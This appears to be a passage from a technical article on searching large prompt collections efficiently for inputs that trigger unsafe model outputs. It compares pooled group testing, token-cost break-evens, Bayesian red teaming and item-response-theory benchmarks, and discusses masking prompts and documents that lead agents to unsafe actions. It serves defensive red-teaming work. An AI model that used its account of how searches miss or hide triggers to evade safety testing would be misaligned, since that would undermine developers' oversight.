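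A tester can estimate how many triggers the search misses by planting known triggers as controls. Suppose the tester adds 20 controls to the 1,000 candidates and the search finds 16 of them. The estimated detection rate is 80%, so if the search also finds four new triggers, there are probably about five besides the controls. With Dorfman's scheme at a cap of eight, the controls add about three pools and up to 140 retests of candidates that share a pool with them. The estimate is rough, since finding 16 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate from 56% to 94%, and it applies only to triggers that resemble the controls.

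The tester can also use the trial pools suggested earlier, which mix known triggers with harmless prompts, to decide whether to pool at all. If the triggers fire in 30 of 100 trial pools, dilution is not a serious problem. If they fire in only five, which is close to the break-even point of 4.4%, the tester should probably test prompts singly. The trial takes 100 queries whether there are 1,000 candidates or a million, so it is more worthwhile for large collections.

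Retesting the members of a positive pool individually removes false positives, and a smaller cap means fewer retests per positive pool. When triggers are random, the tester should keep the pool's unsafe response as evidence, because a prompt that triggers an unsafe output 30% of the time will pass one retest 70% of the time.

Retests cannot recover a missed trigger, and spot checks of the cleared candidates are a weak substitute. If 100 of them are safe when tested alone, up to about 3% of the other 860 or so could still be triggers. That would be about 25 prompts, five times as many as the whole collection was supposed to contain.

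## Does pooling cost less than testing prompts one at a time or choosing them better?

Pooling reduces the number of queries, but model providers mostly charge by the token. At current prices, putting several complete prompts into one query saves little money and can even cost several times as much as testing them one at a time. Pooling saves much more when the model gives one short answer to a whole pool, or when each query takes an expert's time or a slow agent's. Methods that choose prompts better can need even fewer queries, but most estimate how often a model fails without finding the prompts responsible.

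### Counting tokens instead of queries

Suppose that every query starts with the same s tokens of instructions, called the prefix, and that each candidate has l tokens and each answer o tokens. Testing N candidates one at a time uses this many tokens:

**N(s + l + o)**

A fixed design with a appearances per candidate takes aN/c queries. If the model answers every prompt in a pool separately, each query contains one prefix, c prompts and c answers. The total is

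**N(as/c + al + ao)**

Pooling shares each prefix among c prompts, but the model has to read every prompt and answer it a times. It therefore uses fewer tokens only if

**s(1 − a/c) > (a − 1)(l + o)**

With a cap of eight, four appearances, 50-token prompts and 200-token answers, the inequality becomes s/2 > 750, so the prefix must exceed 1,500 tokens. With eight appearances, the left side is zero, so no prefix is long enough.

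If each prompt appears only once, the right side is zero, so pooling always uses fewer tokens. One appearance could be enough for a tester who gets a separate answer to each prompt. The reason to repeat prompts is that answers vary by chance and with the other prompts in the pool.

A trigger can also fail to fire by chance when tested alone. If single testing needs a₁ readings per candidate, pooling saves tokens when s(a₁ − a/c) > (a − a₁)(l + o). A trigger that fires 30% of the time needs nine readings whether it is tested alone or in a pool, so pooling saves tokens with a prefix of any length. If the same trigger fires 20% of the time in a pool, it needs 14 appearances there, and pooling saves tokens only if the prefix exceeds about 170 tokens.

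The length of the prefix varies a lot between tasks. When Xu and colleagues sent queries one at a time in their study of routing, the prefix made up 59.5% of the cost of sorting news stories and 90.1% of the cost of solving mathematical problems. Batches of 16 reduced the share for news stories to 8.4%, and batches of eight reduced the share for mathematical problems to 53.2%. A plain safety test may need almost no prefix, but a test of an agent can need a long one. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, giving a Claude model the company's standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request.

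### Output prices and cached prefixes

The condition is harder to meet at real prices, because Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token on its current models, and a fixed pooled design multiplies the number of output tokens.

Providers also offer a discount on repeated prefixes. They store the model's internal state after it has processed a prefix and reuse it when a later query begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for these cached tokens on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges a tenth on most of its recent models and a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Storing a prefix for a short time costs 25% more than processing it normally, but this adds little to the total when hundreds of queries reuse it.

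Let d be the price of a cached token and v the price of an output token, both as multiples of the normal input price. The break-even condition is then

**ds(1 − a/c) > (a − 1)(l + vo)**

For the same example, with a cap of eight and four appearances, the prefix must exceed these lengths:

| Prices | Break-even prefix (tokens) |
|---|---|
| All tokens cost the same | 1,500 |
| Cached prefix at a tenth, all other tokens the same | 15,000 |
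| Output at five times input, no caching | 6,300 |
| Output at five times input, cached prefix at a tenth | 63,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, cached | 126,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, cached | 252,000 |

Both models can accept prefixes this long, but few safety tests need them. Caching and pooling both reduce the expense of repeating the prefix, so a tester who already uses one gains much less from adding the other.

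Caching has a minimum length of 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI says that padding a shorter prefix to reach the minimum can lower the bill. By its formula, padding saves money over 1,000 queries for any prefix of at least 104 tokens, if cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price. A safety tester would first have to check that the padding doesn't change the model's answers.

### Retests, and one answer for the whole pool

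For Dorfman's scheme, let r be the share of candidates that need a retest, about 3.9% in the running example with pools of eight. If the model answers every prompt separately, the scheme uses N(s/c + l + o) tokens in the first stage and rN(s + l + o) in the second. It uses fewer tokens than single testing if

**s(1 − 1/c − r) > r(l + o)**

Here a prefix of 12 tokens is enough. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and cached prefix tokens cost a tenth as much, the prefix must be about 500 tokens.

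The sum changes again if the model gives one answer to the whole pool, as it does when the candidates are fragments placed around a fixed request. A fixed design then uses N(as/c + al + ao/c) tokens, and pooling uses fewer if

**(s + o)(1 − a/c) > (a − 1)l**

If answers are 200 tokens long, each prompt appears in four pools, and pools are capped at eight prompts, pooling costs less than testing prompts one at a time whenever the prefix is longer than 100 tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, pooling is cheaper even without a prefix.

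The next table shows the cost of testing 1,000 candidates with a 2,000-token prefix at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, which are $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens. The figures exclude the cost of the judge and about a cent for storing the prefix.

| Method (cap of eight) | Queries | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
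| One prompt per query | 1,000 | $12.20 | $4.60 |
| Fixed pools, four appearances, one answer per prompt | 500 | $20.80 | $17.00 |
| Dorfman's scheme, one answer per prompt | 164 | $5.68 | $4.43 |
| Fixed pools, four appearances, one answer per pool | 500 | $6.80 | $3.00 |
| Dorfman's scheme, one answer per pool | 164 | $2.18 | $0.93 |

When each prompt gets a separate answer and the prefix is cached, Dorfman's scheme uses 84% fewer queries than single testing but costs only 4% less. Fixed pools halve the number of queries but almost quadruple the cost. With one answer per pool, Dorfman's scheme costs 80% less than single testing, which saves less than four dollars on a thousand candidates. The saving becomes important with a million candidates, where it is about $3,700 at the same prevalence.

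The same arithmetic applies to a judge that reads stored outputs. Xie and Alanwar show that grading items singly with a cached prefix costs less in input tokens than grading them in uncached batches of k whenever the cached price is below 1/k of the normal price. If the cached price is a twentieth of the normal price, this holds for batches of up to 19. Batches that also use the cache are slightly cheaper than single grading. With 2,000 tokens of grading instructions and Opus 5.5's prices, judging 1,000 outputs singly costs about 38 cents more than judging them in cached batches of 25, which is worth paying for verdicts that don't depend on the rest of the batch.

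### Half price for a delayed answer

OpenAI's *Batch API* offers a 50% discount to testers who can wait up to 24 hours for results, though they often arrive sooner. A batch can hold up to 50,000 requests, and each is a separate query, so the prompts don't influence one another. Anthropic offers the same discount and applies it on top of its caching discount, which reduces the cost of testing 1,000 prompts one at a time from $4.60 to $2.30.

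The discount covers input and output equally, so it doesn't change the break-even prefix, but it favours methods that send all their queries in one round. Single testing and fixed pools both do this, so fixed pools have no advantage in waiting time. Dorfman's scheme needs two rounds and could take two days. Repeatedly halving positive pools of eight takes at least four rounds, including the first pass.

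A tester can avoid most of the delay by sending only the first round in bulk. In the running example with a cached prefix, paying full price for Dorfman's 39 retests adds about nine cents.

### Where queries are scarce

Some services limit the number of requests per customer, but the token limit may take effect first. For Claude Fable 5.2, the lowest standard limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits* are 4,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens a minute. With 200-token answers, the output limit allows 500 answers a minute. A thousand single prompts therefore take about two minutes, while a fixed design with four answers per prompt takes about eight. The request limit takes effect first only if responses average fewer than 25 tokens, which is plausible for a judge's verdicts but not for most answers to test prompts.

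The case for pooling is stronger when people judge the answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that grading a model's answers often requires expensive experts. If an expert takes three minutes per answer, 1,000 answers take 50 hours. Dorfman's scheme with one answer per pool takes about eight hours, while a fixed design with four answers per prompt would take 200. Pooling saves an expert's time only if it also reduces the amount of text to read.

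Agent tasks can be slow as well as expensive. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on its hosted agent service costs $0.58, with no bulk discount. Suppose a tester has 1,000 short documents that an agent might come across in its work, and wants to know which of them lead it to do something unsafe. Testing one document per session takes 1,000 hours of running time and costs $580. With eight documents per session, Dorfman's scheme takes about 164 hours and costs about $95, if the extra documents add little to each session. Pooling eight complete tasks wouldn't give this saving, because the agent would still have to do all eight.

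### Learning from earlier results

A tester can also save queries by testing the most promising candidates first. Red teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, criticised existing methods for sending every test case to the model without learning from earlier results. Their alternative, Bayesian red teaming, starts with a fixed collection of user inputs. Bayesian optimisation, the general technique behind it, works as follows:

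1. Test a few candidates.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the result for every untested candidate and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Test candidates with a high predicted score or a very uncertain one, update the model, and repeat until the queries run out.

Lee and colleagues also aimed to find a variety of failures rather than the same one many times. With the same query limit, their method found significantly more distinct failures than the methods they compared it with.

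This method identifies triggers because it sends individual prompts to the target model. But it gives no assurance about the prompts it never tests, whereas a pooled search puts every candidate in at least one query. It also depends on triggers resembling one another in a way the statistical model can detect. If the five triggers in the running example have nothing in common, the order of testing makes no difference. Finding all five then takes 834 queries on average, and the tester wouldn't know that the fifth was the last.

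### Estimating the failure rate from a small sample

Active testing uses predictions to choose a sample, but its purpose is to estimate a model's average performance. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a low-compute surrogate model to predict where the target model would do badly. They gave those items a higher chance of being sampled, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked for evaluating a target with 70 billion. On text-classification tasks, the method typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with a random sample of the same size.

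Liu and colleagues found that a direct extension of this method to longer generated answers did no better than random sampling. The surrogate and the target were often confident about different items, and the weights magnified the effect of these mismatches. Their replacement divides the items into five groups, according to how much the meaning of the surrogate's answers varies over ten attempts. It then follows a rule from survey statistics called Neyman allocation, which makes the sample from each group proportional to

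**(number of items in the group) × (standard deviation of the results in the group)**

The standard deviations are unknown before testing, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from how consistently the surrogate answered. On knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the method needed 22.9% fewer graded answers on average to reach the same precision.

This doesn't produce a list of triggers, as a small example shows. Suppose a surrogate flags 100 of the 1,000 candidates as risky, and four of the five triggers are among them. With exact standard deviations, the rule would assign about 40% of the tests to this group. If the tester samples 40 risky candidates and 60 others, and finds two triggers among the risky ones and none elsewhere, the estimated number of triggers is 100 × 2/40, or five. The estimate is correct, but the tester has identified only two of the triggers and has left 900 of the 1,000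 candidates untested.

### Safety benchmarks with ten prompts

The largest reported savings come from shortened safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from up to 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which predicts the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt as

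**P = 1/(1 + e^(−g(θ − b)))**

Here θ is the model's overall safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and g is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A prompt's information about θ is g²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. An adaptive test runs the most informative prompt, updates its estimate of θ from the result, and repeats.

For three of the benchmarks, about ten prompts chosen this way estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. Using about ten prompts is a reduction of 97% to 99% from the full benchmarks. The advantage over random selection faded with larger samples, and with 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Much of the reduction in prompts is therefore possible because a small sample is often enough to estimate a score.

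Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used the same approach to rank models on six benchmarks. Where adaptive tests could closely match the ranking from the full benchmark (a rank correlation above 0.90), they reduced the testing needed by at least 80%. The largest reduction was 99.9%, on a benchmark with 5,694 prompts.

These tests estimate a score or a rank, and they tend to leave out the prompts that a search for triggers needs to find. If a model has a 99.5% chance of responding safely to a prompt, that prompt provides about a fiftieth as much information as an equally sharp prompt with even odds, so an adaptive test would rarely use it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed prompts on which all the models gave the same result. Such a prompt doesn't help distinguish those models, but it could still trigger an unsafe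 output from the next one.

### Using prior scores to fill the pools

A tester who wants the full list can still use predictions to decide which candidates to pool. A cheap classifier first estimates the probability that each candidate is a trigger, called its prior score. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model suited to classification, scoring 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens with 200 tokens of instructions costs about three cents.

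Dorfman's formula extends easily to candidates with different probabilities. If p₁ to p_c are the scores of the candidates in a pool, and they are independent, the expected number of queries for that pool is

**1 + c × [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_c)]**

A single likely trigger makes the expression in brackets large, and every other member of the pool then needs a retest. Suppose the other seven members of a pool of eight are almost certainly safe. A candidate with probability x uses an eighth of the pooled query and adds about 8x retests on average, while testing it alone takes one query. Testing it alone therefore takes fewer queries when x exceeds about 11%. The rest can go into pools with candidates of similar risk, with the safest in the largest pools the cap allows.

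Testing the highest-scoring candidates individually and pooling the rest saves few queries under a tight cap, because the small pools still have to cover nearly all the candidates. Suppose the 20 highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates include three of the five triggers. Testing those 20 individually takes 20 queries, testing the other 980 in pools of up to eight takes 123, and retesting the members of positive pools takes at most 16. The total is at most 159 queries, compared with 165 without the scores.

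The better reason to test likely triggers alone is that pooling can weaken or hide them. If a trigger works only some of the time, the tester can repeat an individual test with little compute. A classifier will probably also give high scores to openly harmful prompts, and testing those alone keeps them from suppressing unsafe outputs from the other prompts in a pool.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 candidates are masking prompts. One pass of random pools of eight would then miss about half of the triggers. If the classifier identifies 90 of the masking prompts and the tester sends each one alone, the remaining ten hide only about 7% of the pooled triggers. The search then takes at most 244 queries, 79 more than before but about a quarter of the 1,000 needed for single testing.

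Classifiers will also give some triggers low scores, and these may be the ones developers least expect. The mismatches Liu and colleagues found between surrogate and target models suggest that such errors won't be purely random. Low-scoring candidates should therefore stay in the pools, so that testing can still detect triggers the classifier missed.
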